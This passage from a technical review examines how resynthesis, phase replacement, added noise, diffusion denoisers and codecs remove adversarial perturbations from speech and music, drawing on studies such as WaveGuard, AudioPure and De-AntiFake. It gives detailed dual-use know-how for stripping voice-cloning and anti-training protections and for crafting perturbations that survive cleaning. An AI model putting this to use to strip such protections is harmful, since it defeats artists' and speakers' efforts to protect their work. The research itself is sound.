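$$A'=\sqrt{A^2+2Aa\cos q+a^2}\qquad\qquad \tan\Delta\varphi=\frac{a\sin q}{A+a\cos q}$$

When a is much smaller than A, these are approximately

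$$A'\approx A+a\cos q\qquad\qquad \Delta\varphi\approx\frac{a}{A}\sin q$$

with the shift in radians. The part of the perturbation that points along the original wave makes it stronger or weaker, and the part at right angles to it changes its phase.

With A = 1, a = 0.1 and q = 60 degrees, the exact formulas give a magnitude of 1.054 and a phase shift of 4.7 degrees. Replacing the phase erases the shift but leaves the 5.4% increase in magnitude. If all angles are equally likely, on average half of a small perturbation's energy changes the magnitude and half changes the phase, so replacing the phase removes about half of the energy.

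The approximation fails where the recording is quiet. If A is only 0.01 and the other values stay the same, the magnitude rises to 0.105, more than ten times the original. The phase in that entry comes almost entirely from the perturbation, but replacing it achieves little because the added sound still shows in the magnitude. On the logarithmic scale of a mel spectrogram, the rise is about 20 decibels, compared with less than half a decibel for the louder wave. Perturbers who use a psychoacoustic model often put their changes in these quiet parts, next to louder sounds that mask them.

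Randomising phase works better against a fixed waveform added to many recordings. The recordings have different phases, so the angle q varies between them and the magnitude changes of a cos q cancel on average. This leaves an average rise in magnitude of about a²/(4A), or 0.25% in the example with A = 1. A model that takes waveforms as input could have found the original pattern by averaging, as with the shared image patterns discussed earlier, but little of that pattern remains after phase randomisation. A perturbation that raises the same magnitudes in every recording does not cancel in this way.

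### How an accurate rebuild can restore the perturbation

The calculation assumes that the new phases are unrelated to the old ones. This is true of random phases, but Griffin-Lim looks for phases that fit the magnitudes, which may lead it back towards the old ones. Jaganathan, Eldar and Hassibi (2015), in *STFT Phase Retrieval*, prove that if the windows overlap, the magnitudes alone determine almost every signal that has no zero samples, except for one overall phase. For sound, the recovered waveform may therefore be inverted, which listeners wouldn't normally notice.

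Without overlapping windows, different signals can have the same magnitudes. If one window covers the first value and another covers the second and third, the signals (1, 2, 3) and (1, −2, −3) have identical magnitudes. An extra window over the first two values distinguishes them, because those values add up to 3 in the first signal and −1 in the second.

Jaganathan and colleagues do not discuss adversarial perturbations, but their result implies that a perfect rebuild from complete magnitudes would restore the perturbed recording, including the phase shift of 4.7 degrees. Griffin-Lim therefore removes the phase part of a perturbation only to the extent that the rebuilt signal is inaccurate. Its error in the magnitudes never grows from one round to the next, and in practice it often recovers the right signal when the windows overlap heavily, though recovery is not guaranteed.

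The theorem does not cover every practical setting. It requires the transform to use at least twice as many frequency points as there are samples in a window, while audio software often uses only as many points as samples. If a silence lasts longer than a window, no window contains sound from both sides of it, so the sound on one side may be recovered with its sign flipped relative to the other. Still, the theorem shows that discarding phase may not discard much information.

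A mel spectrogram loses information more reliably. With 80 bands and a new window every 256 samples, it contains 5,000 numbers for each second of sound, compared with 16,000 samples in the waveform. Many waveforms therefore share the same mel spectrogram. Near 7,000 Hz, one band covers about 15 of the STFT's frequencies. If a perturbation raises some of their magnitudes and lowers others at random, the average change in the band is about a third as large as the typical change at a single frequency. The band still shows the full change when a perturbation raises all the magnitudes by the same proportion.

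### Models that read spectrograms, waveforms or codec tokens

Erasing the 4.7-degree phase shift makes no difference to a model that takes only magnitudes as input. Only the 5.4% change in magnitude could have affected that model, and that change is still there. The speech defence in *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* reflects this distinction: it rebuilds spectrograms with a generative network and runs Griffin-Lim only when the speech recogniser needs a waveform.

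Resynthesis can still help when a model is trained on magnitudes, because the rebuilt waveform's magnitudes differ slightly from those used to build it, and these differences may disrupt the perturbation. If so, a more accurate reconstruction would disrupt it less. A model trained on waveforms also receives the phases, so replacing them removes something that could have affected its training.

Many music generators use codec tokens instead. A neural codec converts a short stretch of sound into a few whole numbers, called tokens, each of which points to an entry in its own learned list, or codebook. The first token describes the sound roughly, and each later one describes what the earlier ones left out. The encoder works from the waveform, so phase can affect which tokens it produces. Liu and colleagues observe that inaudible changes in phase can alter the token sequence, and find that tokens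 from later codebooks are the least stable.

They measured stability under a different kind of change, by encoding 0.2-second slices of speech once alone and once as part of a longer recording. EnCodec, a widely used codec, produced the same token in only 40% of positions when it used eight codebooks, and in 61% for the first three. This shows that tokens change easily without any audible reason, but it doesn't show how much of that change is due to phase.

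Because of this instability, replacing the phase could help or hurt someone training on codec tokens. It might undo a perturbation that alters the tokens through small phase changes, but it would also alter the tokens of clean recordings, and unpredictable tokens are harder for a generator to learn. Liu and colleagues retrained a codec to encode recordings similarly with and without slight phase changes, and slices similarly with and without the surrounding audio. Agreement on the slices rose to 71%, compared with 47% for EnCodec at a similar data rate, and a speech generator trained on the new tokens made fewer word errors. If a codec largely ignores phase, both perturbers and trainers would gain less from altering it.

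### Why random phase ruins an image

An edge in an image appears where the light and dark bands of many waves line up. If a trainer randomises the phases of the waves in a portrait, the bands no longer line up and the edges dissolve, leaving a cloudy texture with the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail. Nobody could recognise the face, and a model could learn little from it.

Replacing phase works for sound only because short windows preserve approximate timing and listeners attend mostly to which frequencies are present at each moment. People viewing images rely on the exact position of edges, which depends on phase, so image purifiers have to preserve much of the phase, as FreqPure does at low frequencies.

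### WaveGuard and an attacker who knows about the rebuild

The best-documented test of mel spectrogram inversion comes from speech recognition. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) was designed to detect recordings that an attacker had perturbed to make an already trained recogniser output a chosen phrase. It transcribes each recording before and after a transformation and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. One transformation reduces the recording to an 80-band mel spectrogram, estimates the full magnitudes from it, and then estimates the phases with an algorithm such as Griffin-Lim.

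When attackers did not expect the detector, this version was 100% accurate on three attacks that aimed to produce a chosen phrase and 92% accurate on one that only garbled the transcript. It added about 0.6 seconds of computing time to the recogniser's 2.5 seconds. Hussain and colleagues note that rebuilding changes the mel spectrogram because the estimates of both magnitude and phase are imperfect. This explains how the method can affect a recogniser that reads only mel features.

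Detecting a perturbation is easier than restoring the speech. One attack replaced a sentence with "browse to evil dot com", and rebuilding the signal restored the original sentence almost perfectly. Another attack, designed to withstand room acoustics, inserted a command to cancel a medical appointment. After the rebuild, most of the transcript was nonsense, but it still ended in "appointment", a word the speaker had never said. The transcript changed enough for the detector to catch the attack, but the rebuilt recording would still be damaged training data.

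Hussain and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew the detector completely. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that gives the target phrase τ both with and without the transformation g:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+\ell(x+\delta,\tau)+\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\tau\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon$$

where ℓ is the recogniser's loss for the phrase and c weights the size of the perturbation. Hussain and colleagues wrote a version of the mel conversion and Griffin-Lim through which they could compute gradients, and ran 5,000 steps for each recording. Whenever an attempt succeeded, they reduced the limit by a fifth and continued, in order to find a quieter perturbation.

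The table shows the results for 100 recordings. Perturbation sizes are in the same units as the audio samples, which range from −32,768 to 32,767. The last column gives the probability that the detector ranks a perturbed recording as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Linear predictive coding keeps only the broad shape of the spectrum in each window, stored as 20 numbers, and rebuilds the speech from random noise.

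| Transformation | Starting limit | Average size reached | Target phrase before transformation | Target phrase after transformation | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | 100% | – | – |
| Rounding samples to fewer levels | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
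| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Mel inversion failed as a detector only when the limit rose to 4,000. Even then, only 31% of the rebuilt recordings gave the exact target phrase, but the others came close enough to evade detection. The perturbations were clearly audible, at only 15 decibels below the speech, and about 30 times as large as those needed against an unprotected recogniser. Rounding failed against much quieter perturbations. The scores far below 0.5 mean that the transcripts of perturbed recordings changed less than those of clean ones.

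This is good evidence that mel inversion makes such an attack much harder, though the search may have missed a quieter perturbation that works. The attacker also had a demanding goal, because every part of the recording had to produce the right part of a phrase. Someone who wants to spoil training may need only a slight shift that recurs in thousands of files, and WaveGuard did not test that.

Going further can also remove information a trainer needs. When linear predictive coding is used to rebuild speech from noise, it preserves many of the sounds that distinguish words but removes the regular vibration that gives a voice its pitch. A speech recogniser can tolerate this, but a music generator trained on the output could hardly learn to produce a sung melody.

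### A perturbation made of magnitude alone

If new phase removes only the part of a perturbation at right angles to the original wave, a perturber can leave that part out. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026), a method for protecting voices against cloning, does this, although its main aims are speed and sound quality. It computes the STFT of a recording, changes only the magnitudes, and converts the result back to a waveform using the original phases. The new waveform's phases may still differ slightly from the original, because the altered windows no longer match exactly where they overlap.

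Xu uses a psychoacoustic model to determine which entries of the spectrogram are audible. Audible entries can change by up to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, and inaudible ones can take any value that keeps them inaudible. Within these limits, 80 gradient steps change the recording so that the cloning model's speaker encoder places it close to a different person's voice.

Xu tested whether a speaker verification system would reject voice clones made from protected recordings. The test used 500 recordings from 100 speakers. The system rejected 98.8% of clones made with FreeVC, and 91.2% when Xu first converted the recordings to mel spectrograms and rebuilt them with Griffin-Lim. If the test covered all 500 recordings, the number of accepted clones rose from 6 to 44. This change is too large to be chance, but the protection still worked for more than nine recordings in ten.

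The result fits the geometry, which implies that new phase alone should do almost nothing to such a perturbation. The small effect probably comes from merging frequencies into mel bands and from errors in rebuilding the signal. A filter that weakened very low and very high frequencies, without estimating phase, had nearly the same effect, with 91.6% rejected.

Xu did not test the same rebuild on perturbations that also change phase, so the experiment does not directly show that leaving phase alone made the protection more durable. Xu also gives no figures for clones made from unprotected recordings after Griffin-Lim, so some of the 91.2% may be clones that failed because the rebuild damaged the voice. Cleaning was tested only with FreeVC, where protection was already strong. For another cloning model, TriAAN-VC, the same verification system rejected only 65.6% of clones before any cleaning.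 None of the cloning models was trained on the cleaned recordings.

### A neural vocoder on perturbed voices

A vocoder replaces more of the signal than Griffin-Lim because it generates detail as well as phase. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the vocoder Parallel WaveGAN on speech perturbed to hide who was speaking. Its output differed so much from the original, sample by sample, that they could not align the two waveforms to compare them directly.

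They report the equal error rate of a speaker verification system, which is its error rate when it is set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the right speaker. For male voices, the rate was 1.21% on the original speech and 56.74% on speech with perturbations computed against that same system. Passing the perturbed speech through the vocoder lowered the rate to 13.69%. This removed much of the perturbation's effect, but the error rate was still about eleven times as high as on the original speech.

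The vocoder's own damage could explain some of the remaining errors. Speech recognition errors rose from 4.82% to 8.75% of words, and a standard quality score (maximum 4.5) fell from 3.64 to 2.20. But with a different perturbation of similar size, the same vocoder left an equal error rate of only 8.65%, so at least part of the 13.69% seems to depend on the perturbation.

Adding faint Gaussian noise worked about as well in the same test, with an equal error rate of 13.03%, and kept the quality score at 3.16. Replacing the whole waveform had no clear advantage over this much simpler method. A newer vocoder might preserve voices better, but it might also reproduce the perturbed magnitudes more accurately.

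### The suggestion that random phase would undo music poisoning

The idea of cleaning perturbed music this way appears in an April 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a technology forum. People were discussing an article on the music site CDM about Poisonify, the musician Benn Jordan's proposal to disrupt AI music generators by adding perturbations to songs. The article calls Poisonify a proof of concept because it needs powerful graphics processors and a lot of time and electricity. The article also mentions HarmonyCloak, a related tool from the University of Tennessee.

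In the discussion, jjulius, mk_stjames and Imnimo considered whether findings about protected images also apply to audio. mk_stjames argued that they do, because a music generator can treat a spectrogram as a picture. Riffusion, an early example, was a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on spectrograms of music. mk_stjames also predicted that filtering out inaudible sound and randomising or resynthesising the phase "would likely break this poisoning attack". Imnimo added that cleaning data by adding noise and then denoising should also work on audio, and that developers of protections should have to show why it wouldn't.

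The two halves of the prediction don't fit together well. A generator that learns from pictures of spectrograms, such as Riffusion, normally takes only magnitudes as input, so randomising phase would remove nothing that it uses. Any benefit there would have to come from the filtering or from errors in rebuilding the signal. The suggestion makes more sense for generators that work from waveforms or codec tokens, especially if a perturbation depends on the same waveform pattern in many songs, but less if the perturber expects the rebuild and changes only magnitudes.

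The comment did not include a test. A search found no published experiment that randomised the phase of poisoned music or speech and then trained a model on the result. Such an experiment would also need unperturbed songs rebuilt in the same way, because a generator might learn the audible noise that Griffin-Lim adds.

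## Noise and denoising on speech and music

A developer may train or fine-tune a speech or music model on perturbed recordings, or may only give such a recording to an already trained voice cloner as a reference clip. Most tests of noise and denoising on audio use reference clips, or recordings that a trained speaker verification system checks, rather than training data.

Success in these tests on reference clips shows that a perturbation is fragile, but not that the cleaned recordings are good training material. A faint trace that is harmless in one clip may still become learnable if it recurs throughout a training set, as with images. A generator also learns to imitate whatever the cleaning adds, so one trained on songs with faint hiss may produce hiss, even though a verifier can recognise a voice through it.

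### AudioPure and its two stages

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduces AudioPure, which adapts DiffPure to audio. DiffPure's diffusion model needs inputs of fixed width and height, but recordings vary in length, so AudioPure uses a model that works directly on the waveform. It otherwise follows the same steps as DiffPure, adding only a small amount of noise.

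In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (July 2026), Bai, Chen and colleagues tested which of AudioPure's two stages accounts for its effect. They perturbed recordings with 50 gradient steps to mislead a speaker verification system, then ran AudioPure with and without its denoiser. The table gives the equal error rate in percent. Without cleaning, the rate was 1.25% for unperturbed recordings and 69.35% for perturbed ones.

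| Diffusion steps | Noise and denoising, unperturbed | Noise and denoising, perturbed | Noise only, unperturbed | Noise only, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 5.70 | 5.95 |

Adding noise alone produced almost all of the reduction, and at three steps the denoiser made the results worse. AudioPure also makes the signal slightly quieter when it adds noise, but lowering the volume alone did not change either error rate.

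Bai and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise. That is convincing for this verifier and this attack, but their sound-quality measurements show that at one step the denoiser removed hardly any noise. Its output scored 1.44 on a standard quality scale with a maximum of about 4.5, the same as speech with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about denoisers that do remove the noise.

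A comparison with other cleaners suggests what such a denoiser could do. The team trained a network to choose the noise for each recording instead of drawing it at random. Its training objective rewarded noise that made a fixed verifier rate the cleaned recording as similar to the original. The team then trained a second network to remove this learned noise. The table again gives error rates for the 50-step attack, and its last two columns cover perturbed recordings after cleaning.

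| Cleaning | Equal error rate, unperturbed (%) | Equal error rate, perturbed (%) | Sound quality | Word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 3.78 | 4.69 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 1.44 | 8.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 1.44 | 8.49 |
| Learned noise | 1.75 | 4.45 | 1.61 | 6.15 |
| Learned noise and matching denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 3.59 | 5.80 |

The last row is the most relevant to training data. The matching denoiser restored most of the sound quality, and the perturbation regained only a little of its effect. However, learned noise is also a perturbation, optimised for a verifier, so the test is biased in its favour. Someone training a music generator has no obvious equivalent of the verifier to guide the noise.

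In the quality measurements, the perturbation was about 35 decibels below the speech and the Gaussian noise about 12, so the noise was roughly 13 times as strong. With 16,000 samples in each second of speech, the matched-filter calculation used for images gives √16,000 ÷ 13, which means the perturbation still stands out by about ten standard deviations in every second. It no longer fools the verifier, but a pattern of that strength shared by many training recordings would be easy to detect.

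The denoiser made more difference when the attacker computed the perturbation with the cleaner in place. The error rate then rose to 41.60% for Gaussian noise but only to 10.40% for AudioPure. Since the two produce speech of almost identical quality, the gap may come from the difficulty of computing gradients through the denoiser rather than from more thorough removal. The perturbations tailored to Gaussian noise were also very specific to it, as removing the noise step lowered the error rate on the same recordings to 2.40%.

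### De-AntiFake's test on six voice cloners

Voice cloning is a harder task than speaker verification because a cloner has to reproduce the voice, not just capture enough detail to tell people apart. In a 2025 study, Fan and colleagues, who did not develop the protections, tested AudioPure and other cleaners on cloning. They used six cloners that can imitate a voice without training on it, and five sentences from each of 25 speakers. Three of the cloners generate speech from text (YourTTS, SV2TTS and Tortoise), and three convert one person's speech into another's voice (DiffVC, OpenVoice and SeedVC).

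The study covers three protections. AttackVC changes a recording so that the cloner's encoder no longer places it near the speaker's voice. VoiceGuard changes the waveform directly and uses a psychoacoustic model to make the changes harder to hear. AntiFake computes one perturbation against four different speaker encoders, so that it is more likely to work on a cloner it was not designed for.

Of 750 clones, Fan and colleagues kept only the 739 that at least one of two verifiers accepted as the real speaker when the reference speech was unprotected. The table shows the share each verifier accepted, with the first verifier before the slash and the second after it.

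| Protection | Uncleaned | WaveGuard | WavePurifier | AudioPure | AudioPure and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 0.152 / 0.164 | 0.159 / 0.105 | 0.299 / 0.293 | 0.401 / 0.451 | 0.660 / 0.762 |
| AttackVC | 0.108 / 0.108 | 0.317 / 0.216 | 0.536 / 0.505 | 0.734 / 0.777 | 0.750 / 0.861 |
| VoiceGuard | 0.036 / 0.039 | 0.262 / 0.125 | 0.423 / 0.385 | 0.656 / 0.712 | 0.723 / 0.830 |

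AudioPure defeated most of the protection from AttackVC and VoiceGuard, but well under half of the clones passed the first verifier when AntiFake had protected the clip. The averages for AttackVC and VoiceGuard leave out SeedVC, which takes information from the spectrum as well as from the speaker encoder, because neither method protected against it. This omission does not explain AntiFake's advantage, since its average after AudioPure is still about 0.40 on the five cloners that all three averages share.

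AntiFake is weak against some voice cloners even before any cleaning. Its four encoders do not include those of OpenVoice and SeedVC, and the first verifier accepted 43% of the OpenVoice clones and 33% of the SeedVC clones. People who perturb their recordings can rarely choose which cloner will be used on them, so these two figures may be a better guide to ordinary use than the average.

The WaveGuard column evidently shows mel inversion, a form of resynthesis. Fan and colleagues put only the best of WaveGuard's transformations in this comparison and listed the others separately, and mel inversion is the only one missing from that list. The column's average of 0.159 against AntiFake suggests no effect because opposite changes offset each other. Acceptance rose from 0.034 to 0.328 with YourTTS but fell from 0.331 to 0.153 with SeedVC. Rebuilding the waveform apparently removed some of the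 perturbation and some of the voice, and the balance differed between cloners.

Cruder operations, namely rounding the samples, smoothing the waveform and filtering out high or low frequencies, worked less well, and all left average acceptance by the first verifier at or below 0.222. A version of AudioPure that denoises a mel spectrogram with only 32 bands scored 0.090. Thirty-two bands are enough for a classifier trained on them, but the cloners typically use 80 or more, and rebuilding a waveform from so few distorts the voice badly.

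### Why cleaning blurred the speaker

To find out why AudioPure did not do better, Fan and colleagues looked at the embeddings that the cloners compute from cleaned speech. Recordings of the same speaker clustered again, which suggests that the perturbation had lost much of its effect. But the clusters for different speakers had moved closer together, so the cloners received voices that were more alike, and each cleaned recording lay further from its unperturbed original.

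Their explanation is that a general speech denoiser has learned what speech sounds like but has no information about the particular speaker. A few diffusion steps leave too much of the perturbation in place. With more steps, the noise covers the fine detail that distinguishes a voice, and the denoiser replaces it with detail typical of speech in general. The team heard muffling and artefacts in the output. The bell-curve formula from the discussion of images also predicts that a denoiser will shrink subtle differences between speakers.

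Fan and colleagues therefore added a second diffusion model, the refiner, to undo the blurring. They trained it on ordinary speech paired with the same speech after purification, so it needs no perturbed examples. This works because the cloners treated purified protected speech and purified ordinary speech similarly. The refiner also receives the average spectrum of each speech sound in the sentence. Protections are designed to disguise the speaker and mostly leave the words unchanged, so the words are a fairly reliable guide.

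Refinement raised the second verifier's average acceptance rate across all protections from 0.646 to 0.818. The gain was largest for AntiFake and very small for AttackVC on the first verifier. Without the guide to speech sounds, the average was still 0.786, so most of the benefit came from learning how purification damages speech. Refinement without purification reached only 0.371, since the refiner had not been trained to remove perturbations. In 800 comparisons, twenty listeners also found clones closer to the real speaker when the references had gone through both purification and refinement.

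The blurring is probably a bigger problem for training data than for a single clip. Random errors partly average out over many recordings, but a tendency to make all voices alike would affect every file, and a speech generator could learn it. Refinement might help, although some of the detail it adds is a plausible guess. It is also designed for speech, and instrumental music has no transcript to guide it. To clean music, a trainer would need a denoiser that had learned from music, since one trained on speech would fill in the wrong kind of detail, as an image purifier trained on flowers does with CIFAR-10.

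Computing time is a smaller obstacle. AudioPure took 0.15 seconds per second of speech on one graphics processor, and the two-stage method took 1.4 seconds. At those speeds, processing 5,000 four-minute songs would take about two days with AudioPure and about 20 days with the two-stage method. Music usually has a higher sampling rate than the 16,000 samples per second in this test, so it would take longer.

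The team also tested perturbations that the protector computed with the cleaner in place, using AttackVC and the cloner DiffVC. In the strongest version of their approximate attack, the second verifier still accepted more than 80% of clones after the two-stage cleaning. They acknowledge that stronger methods exist for images and that someone could adapt them to audio, so the result does not rule out a more durable protection.

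### Compression, and a cleaner's knowledge of the perturbation

AudioPure's denoiser was not trained on the perturbations it has to remove. Chen and colleagues, whose October 2025 study also supplied the vocoder results in the discussion of resynthesis, examined how much such training helps. They compared audio compression, added noise and two versions of the same speech denoiser, one trained to remove background noise and the other trained on pairs of original and perturbed recordings. They did not test a diffusion purifier.

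One of the two methods for perturbing speech computes a new perturbation for each recording with repeated gradient steps, and the other generates it in a single pass through a trained network. The results below are for male speakers and the verifier that the perturbations targeted.

| Cleaning | Equal error rate, gradient steps (%) | Equal error rate, single pass (%) | Sound quality, gradient steps | Sound quality, single pass |
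|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 1.21 | 1.21 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| None | 56.74 | 18.62 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| AAC compression | 21.58 | 12.60 | 3.08 | 3.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.03 | 4.92 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| Denoiser trained on background noise | 56.63 | 18.07 | 3.65 | 3.67 |
| Denoiser trained on perturbed speech | 30.67 | 1.31 | 4.03 | 4.31 |

AAC, a common compressed audio format comparable to JPEG for images, stores sound less precisely where listeners are unlikely to notice, so it should damage perturbations hidden there. It reduced the error rate, but adding light noise reduced it more and sounded slightly better. On Chinese speech perturbed by the single-pass method, AAC only lowered the error rate for male speakers from 34.25% to 32.78%, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the recordings.

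An ordinary denoiser had no effect. It had learned to remove sounds such as background noise, and it apparently treated the perturbation as part of the speech. This is a reason to add noise before denoising, as AudioPure does, rather than denoise the file directly.

The denoiser trained on perturbed speech almost completely defeated the single-pass perturbations. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network can more easily learn to predict perturbations that another network produces in a single pass than those produced by many gradient steps. Tools for removing perturbations from images showed a similar weakness, as they needed more examples when the perturbations varied greatly from image to image.

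For the perturbations computed with gradient steps, the trained denoiser brought recordings closer to the originals, but Gaussian noise lowered the verifier's error rate more. The denoiser cut the average squared difference from the original recording from 22.67 to 9.78, removing more than half of the perturbation's energy, but enough of the effective part remained to keep the error rate above 30%. Gaussian noise raised the difference to 138.93 and brought the error rate down to 13.03%. It disrupted the perturbation's effect without removing any of the perturbation. A trainer who worries about traces that recur throughout a collection might prefer the denoiser, although neither result measures the effect on training.

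The team could restore the original speech almost exactly when they trained the perturbing network and the remover together. A speaker might want such a pair so that friends can recover the real voice. An outsider training a model on the speech would not normally have the matching remover.

Neural codecs are another form of compression, and Bai and colleagues tested three of them against the 50-step attack. The error rate fell from 69.35% to 8.65% with AcademiCodec, 9.85% with SpeechTokenizer and 18.85% with DAC. Gaussian noise reduced it to 3.80%. DAC damaged unperturbed recordings the least but also removed the least of the perturbation's effect, while AcademiCodec damaged them the most and removed the most. A music generator that works with codec tokens already applies this compression to every song, so an extra pass through the same codec would probably add little protection.

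### A cleaner that kept the voice intact

The choice of cleaning method can also depend on what happens to the recording afterwards. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to protect people whose speech has been anonymised by replacing the voice and keeping the words. Someone who wants to identify an anonymised speaker can collect ordinary recordings of a suspect, put them through the same anonymiser, and compare the results with the anonymised speech. The defence perturbs those ordinary recordings before the speaker posts them, so that the anonymiser turns them into noise.

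The anonymisers in the study convert speech into a sequence of codewords from a fixed list. The perturbation shifts the speech features enough to change most codewords. For one anonymiser, a perturbation about 34 decibels below the speech raised the equal error rate of the stronger of two identification systems from 14.33% to 44.51%, where 50% is chance level.

Cleaning the perturbed recordings with either AudioPure or light Gaussian noise brought the error rate down to between 20% and 22%, whatever the size of the perturbation. The remaining errors are more likely to come mainly from damage done by the cleaning than from leftover perturbation, which should have caused more errors when the perturbation was larger. Stronger noise damaged the recordings so much that it hindered identification more than the perturbation had.

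A third cleaner, DAP, almost completely removed the protection for perturbations up to that size. DAP is a diffusion model trained on perturbed speech. Unlike AudioPure, it denoises the perturbed recording without adding noise first, so it preserves more of the original sound.

That result looks surprising beside the July study, in which DAP was the weakest diffusion cleaner. It left an error rate of 28.15% under the 50-step attack, against 3.85% for AudioPure, even though Bai and colleagues had trained it on perturbed speech. It also did the least damage to unperturbed recordings, with an error rate of 1.65%. The two studies share several researchers, including one of DAP's developers, so a difference in how they ran it is not an obvious explanation. More probably, the July verifier tolerated noise, so breaking up the perturbation mattered most, while the comparison of anonymised voices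 was sensitive to noise, so preserving the original recording mattered more. The perturbations also had different targets.

Generator training seems closer to the October case, because the model has to learn the fine detail of the sound. Music generators that use codec tokens also depend, like the anonymisers, on discrete codes that small changes can flip. Both similarities suggest that a cleaner's effect on unperturbed recordings matters as much as whether it defeats the perturbation. But the October test perturbed only the reference recordings, and the identification system had trained on unperturbed speech.

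### Protections that target training

*HarmonyCloak* is a protection for instrumental music that aims to make songs useless for training. Li and colleagues give its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\; -\log\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-p}+\delta_{t-p}\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the value at time t in a sequence that represents the music, and $f_\theta$ is a generator that predicts each value from the p values before it. This is the error-minimising method that Huang and colleagues used for images, except that the model predicts the next value instead of a class label. The perturbation δ makes every next value look easy to predict.

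If the generator works on waveforms, adding noise should directly interfere with perturbations that push the training loss to near zero. The model can't predict independent noise from earlier samples, so the loss can no longer fall that far and the model starts learning again. It will also learn some of the noise, so denoising would matter more for a music generator than it did for speaker verification. Denoising with a diffusion model removed nearly all of the effect of error-minimising perturbations on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging but may not carry over to music. Those perturbations worked as cues for ten labels, whereas a song's perturbation may depend on the notes around it.

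Benn Jordan's Poisonify is a public demonstration with perturbed songs. It does not settle whether noise or denoising can strip adversarial perturbations from music, because it is not a controlled comparison of models trained on cleaned and uncleaned music.

*SafeSpeech* computes its perturbation against a stand-in speech synthesiser. It minimises one loss based on the mel spectrogram and another that involves noise, while a third term limits the audible change. Because the mel spectrogram contains no phase, replacing only the phase should leave a perturbation that acts through the mel loss largely intact. The method takes about 10.6 seconds to compute a perturbation for one speaker, and its developers also tested it on live speech.

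The developers report that the protection withstands attempts to remove it, data augmentation, and training procedures designed to counter it. These claims are more relevant to trainers than results on reference clips, because the method targets fine-tuning, but they are the developers' own. Robustness to one kind of cleaning is also weak evidence of robustness to another. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a speech denoiser left a perturbation almost untouched, but adding faint Gaussian noise removed most of its effect.

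## Perturbations built to survive cleaning

Most of the perturbations in the experiments so far were designed without accounting for cleaning. A perturber who expects the trainer to add noise or run a denoiser can include that step when computing the perturbation. Alternatively, they can put it in the parts of a picture or recording that cleaning has to preserve.

### Computing the perturbation through the cleaner

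Suppose that g is the cleaning step and L is a loss that the perturber wants to raise. The perturber can measure L on the cleaned file instead of the published one. Most cleaning is random, so the target is an average over its possible results:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[L(g(x+\delta))\big]\quad\text{with estimated gradient}\quad\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L(g_k(x+\delta))$$

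At each gradient step, the perturber samples K versions of the cleaning, such as K noise patterns, and follows the average of their gradients. This method, called expectation over transformations, avoids perturbations that work only for one particular noise draw. For error-minimising perturbations, the perturber uses the average gradient to lower the loss.

Including the cleaning step when crafting a perturbation works well if the perturber guesses the step correctly. Geiping and colleagues showed this with crops and flips, and Bai and colleagues with Gaussian noise. But robustness to one step need not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues explain in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that the error-minimising perturbations built to resist adversarial training already average over ordinary augmentations. AVATAR's denoiser still removed most of their effect.

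Some cleaning steps, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. Rounding gives the same output for a range of inputs, so its gradient is almost always zero. The perturber can run the real step forwards but replace its gradient with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, a function that returns its input unchanged is close enough. A good substitute for a long chain of denoising steps is much harder to find.

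### Why diffusion purifiers are hard to optimise through

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, consider someone who purifies protected photos and then fine-tunes an image generator on them. Ideally, the protector would solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\theta}\;L\big(\mathrm{Pure}(x+\delta);\theta\big)$$

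where Pure is the purifier and θ stands for the generator's parameters. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and each step multiplies it by a matrix that describes how a small change in the step's input alters its output. If every step passed on 95% of a change, 100 steps would pass on about 0.6% of it. If every step amplified the change by 5%, it would grow about 130 times.

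Computing the gradient through a purifier also takes a lot of memory. Yang and colleagues needed up to 25 gigabytes for only five steps of a two-gigabyte purifier on 256 × 256 pixel images. At that rate, 100 steps would take several hundred gigabytes. Nie and colleagues proposed a method that keeps memory use constant, but its computing time still grows with the number of steps.

Even an exact gradient may not help much, because the purifier's output is random. Yang and colleagues purified a clean picture and its perturbed version 100 times each, at two strengths, and plotted the inputs and outputs in two dimensions. The two inputs nearly coincided, while the outputs spread over a much wider area. Such plots distort distances, but the result agrees with Liu and Wei's measurements. The randomness again matters less in a large training set, where it tends to average out.

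The purifier's design makes it a difficult target in three further ways:

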